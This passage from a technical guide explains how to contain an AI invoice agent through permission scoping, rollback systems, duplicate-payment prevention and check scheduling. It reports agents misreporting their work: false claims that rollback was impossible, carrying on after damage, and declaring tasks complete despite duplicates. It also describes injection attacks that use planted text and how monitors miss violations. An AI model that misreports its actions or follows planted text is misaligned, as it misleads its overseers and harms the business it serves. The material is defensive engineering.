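which means that at every point in the run, if action *a* destroys something, somebody must have approved it earlier. The researchers applied the rules to recorded runs. The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of 483 attacks built from harmless steps, but also 29.3 per cent of ordinary runs. In banking tasks they flagged 79.2 per cent of ordinary runs, which would make them useless for blocking payments. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so in practice the payment rule fired whenever there was a payment.

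Kekatos and colleagues also tested a rule about where a payee's account number had come from. A single planted line of text defeated a simple version of the rule in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. When they tied the number to the lookup that had supplied it, the planted text no longer worked and false alarms did not increase. This is another reason to have ordinary software look up suppliers' account numbers.

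### A policy for the invoice agent

With these corrections, the company can turn the task specification into a one-page policy. A clerk handles invoices above €5,000 during the day, so they never enter the agent's queue.

1. **Credentials.** The agent's account can read invoices, orders and delivery notes, and can add provisional ledger entries, payment lines and exceptions. It cannot edit supplier files or log in to the bank.
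2. **Tools.** The harness accepts calls for those actions only and refuses all others.
3. **Payments.** Each invoice gets at most one payment line, of no more than €5,000. The harness fills in the account from the supplier's file. Payments against an order, including those from earlier nights, may not exceed its value.
4. **Isolation.** The agent cannot run scripts. The network allows connections only to the document store, the ledger, the payment queue and the model's provider.
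5. **Caps.** The run ends after six hours, 2,000 tool calls or €250,000 in prepared payments.
6. **Safe stop.** The run also ends if the log or the order database is unreachable, or after three refused payments. The harness then removes any unfinished entry, leaves the batch unreleased and lists the remaining invoices for the finance staff.

The agent cannot edit this policy or the software that applies it. Changes go through a person during working hours.

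### Passing authority to another agent

The invoice agent might have a second agent read the delivery notes. If the second agent inherits the first one's account, a misleading delivery note can lead it to add payment lines, which its job does not require.

In *Bounded Agents*, software outside the models calculates a smaller authority at each hand-over. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions that are forbidden (X). The new agent's scope combines the first agent's scope with the scope of its own role:

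S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The new agent gets only the permissions that both scopes contain, and every prohibition from either. For the delivery notes, this leaves the right to read one type of document. The first agent's spending also counts against the new agent's budget from the start. The company should track all its agents' spending with one counter. Otherwise, two agents that each received the full remaining budget could together prepare €500,000 in payments.

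The forbidden combinations are pairs of actions that an agent may take separately but not in the same session. An agent may have permission to read confidential files and to send external email, but once it has done one, the software refuses the other until the session ends. The paper proves that no forbidden outcome can occur if the list includes a pair of actions that each outcome requires and the software handles requests one at a time. The protection therefore depends on the list being complete. On a benchmark with 544 data-theft cases, the complete list stopped all of them, but 39.9 per cent succeeded when one pair was missing.

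In the paper, Xabier Muruaga also inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs, so the results did not depend on whether the attack fooled the model.

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Altering records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

This protection made the agent less useful. It completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and 13.9 points fewer when the system refused them all. In banking, the losses were 10.0 and 18.8 points. The system also does little to stop a single harmful call within the agent's scope, and 60.4 per cent of such attacks succeeded on the benchmark that included the data thefts. Its memory lasts for one session, so an agent can read a file in one session and send it in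 the next. To avoid this problem, the invoice policy counts payments from earlier nights. All the tests used synthetic tasks, and Muruaga designed the attacks meant to evade the system.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing to run and cannot be changed by persuasion. But *ToolGuardian* (2026), which compares rules with a model as evaluator, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a mistaken rule will be wrong every time it applies. A model can recognise a suspicious invoice that no rule describes, but it can also miss one, and each judgement costs money and takes time. When Yu and colleagues had a model check every call that changed a record, runs took 74 per cent longer on average.

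Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a policy, often through a combination of steps.

| Method | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| A model as judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 | 5 |
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |

The judge did better than either set of single-call rules, but it had access to the whole run. VIGIL, the researchers' own system, also checks the whole run but uses fixed rules. Its result suggests that AgentSpec and Progent were weak here mainly because they check one call at a time, not because they use rules. On two other benchmarks, where one call is usually enough to reveal a violation, AgentSpec caught 96.7 and 93.1 per cent of them.

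Progent raised the 47 false alarms because it blocks any command that the policies don't list, and the policies rarely listed every safe command. This is a serious objection to fixed rules for an agent with a general-purpose command line. It matters much less in a closed environment, where the invoice agent has only a few tools and the company can list every permitted call.

Rules do not guarantee a benefit. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from the rule gates it measured on τ²-bench, although Yu and colleagues found large reductions in violations on the same benchmark. The choice of rules probably matters a great deal.

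Models can help write these rules. OpenAI's o1, given examples, wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87.3 per cent of risky code. But in Yu and colleagues' airline test, 36.7 per cent of the rules a model drafted had structural faults. In VIGIL, a model turned a restriction on bulk calendar changes into one on any calendar change. A person should therefore review each rule before software enforces it.

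The company can combine fixed rules with a separate model as a judge, provided the judge can only hold payments back. Every payment line must first satisfy the rules. The judge may then send a suspicious one to the finance staff, but it cannot approve a payment that the rules have blocked. If the judge is fooled, the caps still limit the loss. At the false-alarm rate in Li and colleagues' test, the judge would wrongly hold back about two of the agent's 30 invoices a night, which a clerk could review in a few minutes.

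## Undoing an agent's work and starting again

An agent will sometimes make mistakes without breaking any rule or exceeding any cap, as when the invoice agent charges ten invoices to the wrong orders. When somebody notices, the company has to restore the ledger and let the agent try again, but a careless restart can do more damage than the original mistake.

### What recovery has to cover

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents mishandling files on their users' computers. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 207 of them describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among those that showed whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved permanent loss, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about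 a file they restored in a minute, so these shares probably overstate the permanent losses. They also don't show how often agents cause damage.

The reports are more useful as a guide to what backups miss. In 42 per cent of cases, the harm reached beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Git, the version-control program many programmers rely on to undo changes, tracks only selected files inside a project and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Backups also cannot undo the leaking of secrets, which made up 17 per cent of cases.

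The agent's own account is an unreliable guide to whether anything needs undoing. In 68 per cent of the cases that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11 per cent it gave a false account, as Replit's agent did when it told Lemkin that rollback was impossible.

An agent does better when it can see what its commands changed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that stages an agent's changes until the user commits them. It also saves a restore point after each command and lists the affected files for the agent. They tested it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. Without YoloFS, it avoided the damage in only one, by asking the user first.

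In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But the test projects had at most 41 lines of code, and a deleted file would be harder to spot among hundreds of legitimate changes.

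### Recovery rules for the harness

The company can build six rules into the harness, which then apply whatever the model requests.

1. Before each group of ten invoices, the harness saves a restore point. It covers the provisional ledger entries, the payment queue, the exceptions list and the agent's context, meaning the text the model works from.
2. The company keeps backups under a separate account, and the agent's credentials cannot delete or overwrite them.
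3. The harness stages every irreversible action. If it cannot stage an action, the agent may not take it.
4. For each effect outside the company, somebody names the compensation in advance and says who will carry it out. The harness treats a tool without a named compensation as irreversible.
5. The harness retries a failed group at most twice.
6. If the second retry fails, the harness returns to the last good restore point and makes a safe stop.

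So far, the invoice agent has no effects outside the company. Suppose the company adds a tool for emailing suppliers to ask for missing order numbers. The named compensation could be a correction sent by a clerk, but the supplier would still have read the first email. The harness should hold each email in a queue until it passes a check, with the clerk's correction used only for errors that the check misses.

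Undoing work in the wrong order can cause new errors. If the harness removes a ledger entry but leaves the payment line that depends on it, the company will make a payment that its books do not show. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that blocks any undo action that would leave dependent work behind. For an invoice, the harness should remove the payment line before the ledger entry.

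A repair can also hide the problem it was meant to fix. If the ledger total does not match the payment total, an agent could clear the alert by deleting the invoice that causes the difference. Chang and Geng therefore forbid a repair from erasing the evidence that triggered it, unless the system has verified that the problem is gone. They also limit how much a repair may change and how many attempts the agent gets, and they require each repair to pass the same checks as ordinary work.

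In a pilot, four language models proposed 40 changes to plans that were already under way. The system accepted 24 and rejected 16, and it committed no change that broke a written rule.

### How Cordon holds back a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that treats an entire agent task as one transaction. In the main example, an agent investigates a service failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the fault and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the message might disclose the key.

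Cordon intercepts every tool call before it runs and attaches it to the task's transaction. It then works in three phases.

1. **Prepare.** Cordon writes the agent's note to a private copy of the files. The agent can read its own changes there, but they do not affect the real files. The chat message goes into a queue of pending effects, along with its recipient, its approval status and a unique reference that guards against sending it twice. Cordon also records what the agent derived from what: the summary came from the logs, and the message came from the summary. This record still connects the message to the key if the model has reworded or encoded it.
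2. **Validate.** When the work is ready to commit, Cordon examines the file changes, the queue, the record of origins and the agent's permissions together. In the example, it would find a path from the secret key to the chat channel and check whether anybody had authorised it.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the transaction passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the approved messages. Otherwise, it discards the private copy and cancels the queue.

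Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction T as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cordon may commit only if the whole task satisfies C_t, every outside effect is still in the set of queued effects E, and Cordon can still undo the agent's local writes W and deletions D. C_t stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force at time t.

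A crash during the commit could leave only some of the changes in place, so Cordon first saves a list of everything it is about to do. After a crash, it compares the list with the files and either finishes the commit or rolls it back. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed. If the crash interrupted a command, a person has to review the transaction, because Cordon cannot determine how much of the command ran.

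#### The test of Cordon

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, which included hidden changes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions.

| Method | Stopped before commit, of 45 | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain execution | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters modelled on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The 45 out of 45 is less impressive than it looks because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around risks that emerge across several steps, the problem Cordon addresses, and wrote the adapters that represented its competitors. The result still supports checking a task as a whole, because many of the existing defences checked only one prompt, call or output at a time. Cordon did not seem to hinder ordinary work. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, it completed 90 and 100 per cent of tasks, compared with 87.5 and 100 per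 cent for the plain agent.

In a separate test, they ran five scripted failures three times each, rolled them back and checked whether the work could continue.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median file differences left | Runs that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

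Git left new files behind because it was not tracking them. Its clean command removed them, but Git still failed to restore file permissions in one of the five scenarios. The differences in speed hardly matter for a model that takes seconds to answer.

Cordon's rollback is quick partly because Cordon copies the working files before it runs a command. Copying takes longer for a large project. To save time, Cordon skips some folders, including the one that holds Git's history, so the history needs a separate backup. Tasks took 22.7 per cent longer on average, including waiting time, when a person approved every request.

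Cordon's guarantees cover only effects that it can observe and hold. They may not cover a plugin that contacts an outside service directly, and Cordon cannot recall a message after releasing it.

### Other ways to hold or reverse changes

Cordon mainly prevents bad changes from taking effect, whereas *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps a stuck agent go back and finish its task. It saves the agent's context and files together at each step. When the agent decides it is making no progress, it picks an earlier restore point and writes a short note on what went wrong. AgentRewind restores the files and context, then adds the note.

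In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files without changing six deliberately damaged ones. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on from there made replacements for the damaged files, but they did not match the originals. Another agent restarted from the beginning 26 times, losing its repairs each time, and never finished. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and completed the task.

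AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent. Removing parts of AgentRewind had a large effect.

| What AgentRewind restored or kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Files, context and the note | 87.8% |
| Files and the note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| No rollback at all | 62.2% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and the note, but not the files | 43.9% |

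Two of the incomplete versions did worse than no rollback. An agent whose context is restored without its files works from an outdated description of the folder, and an agent that restarts without a note about what went wrong may repeat its mistake. The invoice agent's restore point should therefore include its context along with its files, and the harness should tell the agent why it failed when it restarts the agent.

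Zhuang and colleagues also restarted 50 runs that had failed the same requirement five times in a row. Only 8 per cent recovered when the agent was told to try a different approach, compared with 30 per cent when it used AgentRewind. Most runs stayed stuck with either method, which supports a low cap on retries. The tests gave the agent reliable feedback about the first requirement it had failed, and a company would have to supply such checks. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace and cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services.

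*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) deals with outside services by declaring in advance how to handle each tool's effects. It carries out reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, immediately. If the task fails, it runs the declared compensations, undoing each action before the ones it depends on. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until the task commits. Declaring a tool's class and any compensation takes about 17 lines of code.

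They ran 500 trials in which a task failed and its message should never have gone out.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Return to a restore point and run again | 200 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the message tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out. The protection depends heavily on each tool's label, since one wrong label removed most of it (last row).

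Atomix cannot make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If the company sends 20 separate transfers and the connection fails after the twelfth, only twelve suppliers have been paid. Only the bank can prevent this, for example by accepting or rejecting the whole batch as one file.

Cordon and Atomix both depend on tools describing their effects correctly. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the controls around the virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains the agent and everything it runs, so it treats a file written by a script the same as one written by a tool. It releases actions its policy clearly allows, refuses those the policy forbids and holds the uncertain ones. The agent carries on as though a held action had succeeded, and a person or another model decides on it later, when there is more evidence.

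For example, a web page might tell the agent to add a small program that runs whenever the agent saves code. This could be a normal part of setting up a project, but if the program then tries to send out a private key, its purpose is clear, and Kairos can discard it before it reaches the user's real files.

On AgentDojo, Kairos cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of tasks, about the same as an unprotected agent. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos's decisions but not the barrier around the virtual machine.

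Delaying decisions causes problems when later steps depend on them. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90 per cent of their usual performance after one held action, but only 62 per cent after two or more. Kairos also cannot roll back the agent's context, so if it refuses an action the agent has treated as successful, it has to notify the agent. It cannot hold a request for information, because the agent needs the answer before it can continue.

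The invoice agent can use a simpler rollback method than any of these systems, because all its effects are entries in software that the company controls. An ordinary database transaction for each group of invoices, together with the unreleased payment batch, provides most of the same protection. If the company later lets the agent run scripts, the company will need something like Cordon's private copy or Kairos's outer boundary.

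### Why a restored agent may pay twice

All this lets the company restore its own systems. It does not roll back the bank's records, so an agent that can pay directly could make duplicate payments.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes the payment, then requests a receipt from another service. The service returns a garbled reply, the agent crashes, and the harness returns the agent to a restore point from before the payment.

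| Moment | Agent's context | Bank's records | Bob has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness saves a restore point | Payment still to make | No payment | $0 |
| Agent pays, using reference A | Payment made | A: $500 | $500 |
| Agent crashes and harness restores it | Payment still to make | A: $500 | $500 |
| Agent pays again, using reference B | Payment made | A: $500, B: $500 | $1,000 |

Banks and other services often prevent accidental repeats by requiring a unique reference with each request. If the same reference arrives twice, the service returns the first result without acting again. A conventional program resends the saved reference, but a restored model may generate a new one, which makes the request look like a new payment. Turning off the randomness in the model's output does not reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

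If the same crash happened after every attempt, n restores would lead to n + 1 payments. A retry cap limits the loss but does not prevent it. With the cap of two retries, Bob could still receive $1,500.

Zheng and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulated bank, using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten runs that returned to a restore point, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. This shows that restoring caused the duplicates. It doesn't show how often they would occur in practice, because the test was small and used one model, and the researchers had placed the restore point just before the payment, where a repeat was most likely.

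They also looked for related problems in 12 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found user reports or warnings for every one. In LangGraph, for example, tools could run again when a task resumed, and Google warns in its documentation that rewinding an agent does not undo its effects on outside systems. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Some of the reports describe double execution with no restore involved, so they show that duplicates are a common complaint but not that restores usually cause them.

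A better model is less likely to repeat a request if it still has a record of sending it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents that had acted but never received confirmation. Frontier models instructed to act exactly once caused a duplicate in only 0.5 per cent of episodes, because they checked the outcome before retrying. Weaker models caused one in 18 per cent. A restored agent may have no record of sending anything, so it has less reason to check. In 90 per cent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the company should check the bank's records for duplicates rather than rely on the agent's report.

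### When the restored parts disagree

The harness cannot ensure that each payment is made exactly once just by choosing when to record it, because the bank and the agent's saved state are separate systems and one of them has to change first. If the harness pays before it records the payment, a crash between the two steps can lead to a second payment. If it records the payment first, a crash before it pays can leave the supplier unpaid, because the restored agent finds the payment marked as done.

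Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They interrupted each workflow between the two steps and then resumed it. Acting first led to a repeated or missing action in 90 workflows, and recording first did so in 93. These rates apply only to interruptions at the worst moment, which should be rare, but neither order is safe when one happens.

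Wu and colleagues also ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five agent systems and restored each run from a randomly chosen point. The restored agent lost track of an outside effect in only 2.3 per cent of the 1,735 runs, mainly because few of the tasks had any. Much more often, in 28 per cent of runs, the system restored files and conversation from different moments. All of these runs came from two products, Hermes and Cline, and made up about 70 per cent of those two products' runs.

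For the invoice agent, such a mismatch could mean that the ledger goes back to invoice 20 while the agent's notes still list invoices 21 to 30 as posted. The agent would then skip those ten invoices. The harness has to restore the ledger, the queue and the context from the same restore point.

Even a consistent restore point can be out of date. In 11 per cent of runs, the restored agent relied on something outside the system that had since changed. For example, a clerk might cancel an order after the harness saves a restore point that lists it as open. After a restart, the agent should check the current status of its orders before it posts anything.

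### Returning the recorded result or starting a new branch

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. The log would remain when the harness restores the agent. A small language model would then compare each new call with the log, focusing on the recipient and the amount and ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times.

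- If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded result and does not run the tool. The restored agent asks to pay Bob $500, receives confirmation of the original payment and continues with its task.
- If the call differs in substance, for instance because it names another recipient, ACRFence blocks it and displays the earlier record. The call can go ahead only if somebody explicitly starts a new branch, which marks it as a new decision and not a repeat.
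- If the agent tries to use an approval that it has already spent, ACRFence warns it before the call runs.

Zheng and colleagues tested the faults but did not build the remedy, so its error rate is unknown. The comparison could wrongly flag a second genuine $500 payment to Bob as a repeat, or miss a repeat because its description was reworded.

The invoice company can avoid most of this uncertainty because every invoice already has a number. If the company ever lets the agent pay directly, the harness, rather than the model, should build the payment reference from the supplier's number and the invoice number. A restored agent would then send the same reference, and the bank would recognise the repeated payment.

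*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* supports this approach. When software automatically attached a reference to every action, 99 per cent of episodes had the intended effect exactly once. The services' original terms did not always allow references. Under those terms, even perfect knowledge of each request's outcome raised the figure only to 87 per cent, because a request without a reference can reach a service twice. Automatic retries that the agent did not know about reduced success from 72 to 50 per cent. The company should switch off such retries for any service that does not accept references.

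### Keeping a record of used approvals

A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves one payment of €9,000 to a machine supplier. The agent makes the payment, fails at a later step and returns to a restore point from just after the approval. Its context now contains an approval that looks unused, and the agent might use it to pay the same invoice again or a different one.

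Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated service. When the service checked only that an approval was genuine, it accepted a used approval in both attempts. When it kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. They also cite a report of the problem occurring without a language model, in which single-use access tokens reappeared after somebody restored a copy of HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys.

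The system that carries out the action should store the list of used approvals where restoring the agent cannot change it. Each approval should name the invoice, amount and recipient, because a general approval for "one payment" would still let the agent pay the wrong supplier. The system should mark the approval as used in the same transaction that accepts the payment.

The retry counter has to keep its value when the harness restores the agent. Otherwise every retry counts as the first and the cap never takes effect. Restoring an old spending total after real payments have gone out gives the agent part of its budget back. The harness should instead calculate spending by adding the payments already made to the lines now staged in the queue, because a rollback removes staged lines but not completed payments.

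### Restarting the invoice agent

If a check finds that the agent has charged invoices 21 to 30 to the wrong orders, the harness should follow a fixed recovery sequence rather than have the model plan its own recovery.

1. Block new tool calls and wait for any current call to finish or time out.
2. Copy the log and the faulty entries to storage that the agent cannot change, so that the finance staff can find the cause later.
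3. Restore the ledger entries, payment queue, exceptions list and agent's context from the restore point before invoice 21.
4. Compare the restored state with records that did not go back, including emails already sent, approvals already used and orders that clerks have changed.
5. Add a short note to the context saying which orders were wrong and why the check rejected them.
6. Increase the retry counter and let the agent begin again at invoice 21.

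The agent leaves the first 20 invoices as they were and repeats only ten. The harness should make a safe stop if both retries fail, or if the comparison in step 4 finds something the harness cannot explain, such as an email with no matching log entry. By morning, the finance staff would then have 20 finished invoices, an unreleased payment batch and a list of ten invoices to handle themselves.

The company should rehearse this before the agent's first night of real work. A good test is to cut the connection just after an email leaves the queue but before the harness records it as sent, then count how many copies arrive at a test address. Interrupting the agent while it is idle would be too easy a test.

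## How often to check the work

The recovery sequence begins only after a check has found a mistake. If checks are far apart, the agent has to repeat a lot of work whenever a check fails. If they are too close together, they use more resources than the work itself. Under simple assumptions, we can calculate the best spacing.

### The cost of a finished step

Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a check takes as much work as c steps. The harness runs a check after every block of k steps. If any of those steps is wrong, the harness restores the state from before the block and the agent redoes all k steps.

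All k steps are right with probability p^k, so a block takes 1/p^k attempts on average. Each attempt costs k + c, and the block eventually yields k finished steps. The expected cost per finished step is therefore

(k + c) / (k p^k).

To find the best k, let λ = −ln p, which is almost the same as the error rate 1 − p when errors are rare. The logarithm of the cost is ln(1 + c/k) + λk. It is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when k² + ck = c/λ. Solving for k gives

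k = (−c + √(c² + 4c/λ)) / 2.

When errors are rare, the best interval between checks is close to √(c/λ), so a check that costs four times as much should run about half as often. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and shows that the cost curve has a single lowest point, so the best whole-number interval is one of the two on either side of the solution.

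For the invoice agent, each invoice is one step, p = 0.99 and c = 5. The formula gives 19.9, so the best block is 20 invoices.

| Check after every | Chance that a block is right | Cost per finished invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invoice | 99% | 6.06 |
| 10 invoices | 90% | 1.66 |
| **20 invoices** | **82%** | **1.53** |
| 50 invoices | 61% | 1.82 |
| 200 invoices (only at the end) | 13% | 7.65 |

A value of 1 would mean no errors and no checks. At five tool calls per step, checking in blocks of 20 takes the equivalent of about 1,530 calls a night, within the budget of 2,000. Checking every invoice, or only at the end, would take more than 6,000.

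The cost per invoice changes little between blocks of 10 and 50, which helps because nobody knows p exactly. If a script handles the 170 easy invoices and leaves the agent only the 30 unusual ones, p will probably be lower. At p = 0.95, the best block is eight invoices. A block of ten costs 2.51 per invoice and a block of 20 costs 3.49. The harness already saves a restore point every ten invoices, so checking at each restore point is sensible until the company has good evidence that p is as high as 0.99.

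Shorter blocks also lead to fewer safe stops, because the harness allows only two retries. At p = 0.99, some block will fail all three attempts on about 6 per cent of nights with blocks of 20, and on about 2 per cent with blocks of 10.

### When the cost of a check depends on the block

The formula has a fixed c, but comparing 20 entries with their delivery notes takes longer than comparing ten. Zhao and colleagues show that if the time a check takes is strictly proportional to the number of steps it covers, checking every step is best. But most checks also include some fixed time. Suppose a check takes as long as one step to start, plus a fifth of a step per invoice. Checking a block of 20 still takes as long as five steps, but the best block size is now nine invoices.

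The company can therefore run light checks on every invoice and thorough ones at intervals. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the agent gets 5 per cent of steps wrong. A light check takes a fifth as much work as a step, misses 1 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good steps. A perfect check of a whole block takes as much work as two steps.

| Policy | Cost per finished step |
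|---|---|
| Perfect check about every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks on every step, no rollback | 1.63 |
| One cheap check on every step, perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 |

They also tested the interval formula on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers. The model got about 4.9 per cent of steps wrong. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the formula predicted that the best of the tested intervals would be 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and the measurements matched each prediction. In a separate comparison of policies, 1 of 100 chains failed with a check every four steps, while 49 of another 100 failed without checks. The checker was a program that could calculate the right answer, an advantage few companies will have.

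### The rule for saving long computations

Operators of supercomputers face a similar problem when they decide how often to save a long computation. The usual answer is the Young–Daly rule, which Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive in a few lines. If saving takes time C and the operator saves after every W of work, saving wastes a fraction C/W of the time. A crash happens every μ on average and destroys, on average, half an interval of work, which wastes a further W/2μ. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

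W = √(2μC).

For the invoices, μ corresponds to 1/λ and C to c, so the Young–Daly rule gives about 32 invoices, compared with 22 from the approximation √(c/λ). They differ by a factor of √2 because a crash stops the computation immediately, on average halfway through an interval, whereas an agent that makes a wrong ledger entry carries on to the end of the block and then has to redo all of it. An error therefore wastes twice as much work as a crash. Using the Young–Daly figure here would raise the cost only slightly, from 1.53 to 1.59 per invoice.

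*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) analyses errors that are detected some time after they occur. If the delay doesn't depend on how often the operator saves, it adds a constant loss per error and leaves the best interval unchanged, including the factor of 2. That factor disappears when only the next scheduled check can reveal the error. In either case, the newest restore point may already contain the mistake. If the company saves every ten invoices but checks every 20, the agent has to go back after a failed check to the last restore point that passed one.

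Saving much less often than the rule recommends can add little overhead. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a language model on 504 graphics processors. Each save took about 18 seconds and failures came every 56.2 hours on average, so the rule gave an optimal interval of 44.9 minutes. The operators saved every 133.5 minutes. Saving and lost work together took an estimated 2.2 per cent of running time, compared with about 1.3 per cent at the optimal interval.

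The rule assumes that a failure is equally likely at any moment. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that hardware often fails more at the start of a run, in which case the intervals should start short and grow. A company could do the same with a new agent, lengthening the intervals between checks as its record improves.

### Checks that miss errors

So far the check has been perfect. Suppose instead that it catches 90 per cent of bad blocks and never rejects a good one. With blocks of 20, an attempt is good with probability 0.818. It is bad and passes anyway with probability 0.182 × 0.1 = 0.018. Among the blocks that pass, the bad share is

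0.018 / (0.818 + 0.018) = 2.2 per cent.

A night has ten blocks, so the chance that at least one bad block gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.022)^10, or about 20 per cent.

| Bad blocks the check catches | Nights on which a bad block gets through | Cost per finished invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 1.52 |
| 90% | 20% | 1.50 |
| 50% | 65% | 1.38 |

The check that misses the most faulty blocks appears to be the cheapest, because the agent has fewer blocks to redo. A company that compares checks by running cost alone would therefore choose the wrong one. It also needs to measure the miss rate, for example by planting wrong entries and counting how many the check misses.

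Checking more often does little to reduce missed errors. If the check that catches 90 per cent of errors ran after every invoice, an error would still get through on 18 per cent of nights. A second check would help much more, provided it misses different errors. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of errors would together miss 1 per cent if their misses were unrelated. Zhao and colleagues found that their model's mistakes as a checker depended on which answer it was judging, so asking the same model twice may add little.

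False alarms raise the cost. If the 90 per cent check also rejected one good block in ten, the cost per invoice would rise from 1.50 to 1.66.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Wang and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Real errors tend to come in groups, so a block can turn out better or worse than the formula predicts.

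*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated success over the whole sequence, because errors were concentrated in some runs and left others clean. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared short and long tasks over 23,392 runs and found the opposite, that assuming independent errors overestimated success on long tasks. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed 33.0 per cent of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2 per cent. The paper attributes such gaps to agents that persist in a mistake, though the longer tasks may also have been harder at each step.

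A company can avoid the problem by measuring blocks directly. It can run the agent on old invoices, measure the share of blocks of ten and of 20 that are entirely correct, and use those shares in the formula in place of p^k.

An error that a check misses can also make later errors more likely, because it stays in the model's context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and estimates that it accounted for roughly 20 per cent of failures on one benchmark of realistic tasks and 48 per cent on another, although judging which step was wrong was subjective. For the invoice agent, one misread supplier name early in the night could spoil several later blocks, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't measure how many invoices are wrong on a bad night.

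The second assumption is that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. According to *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), restoring a state that still contains the obstacle will reproduce the failure. If the agent is working from a withdrawn price list, all three attempts will fail in the same way, and the average of 1/p^k attempts doesn't apply. Because some errors can survive a restore, the retry cap has to stay whatever the formula predicts.

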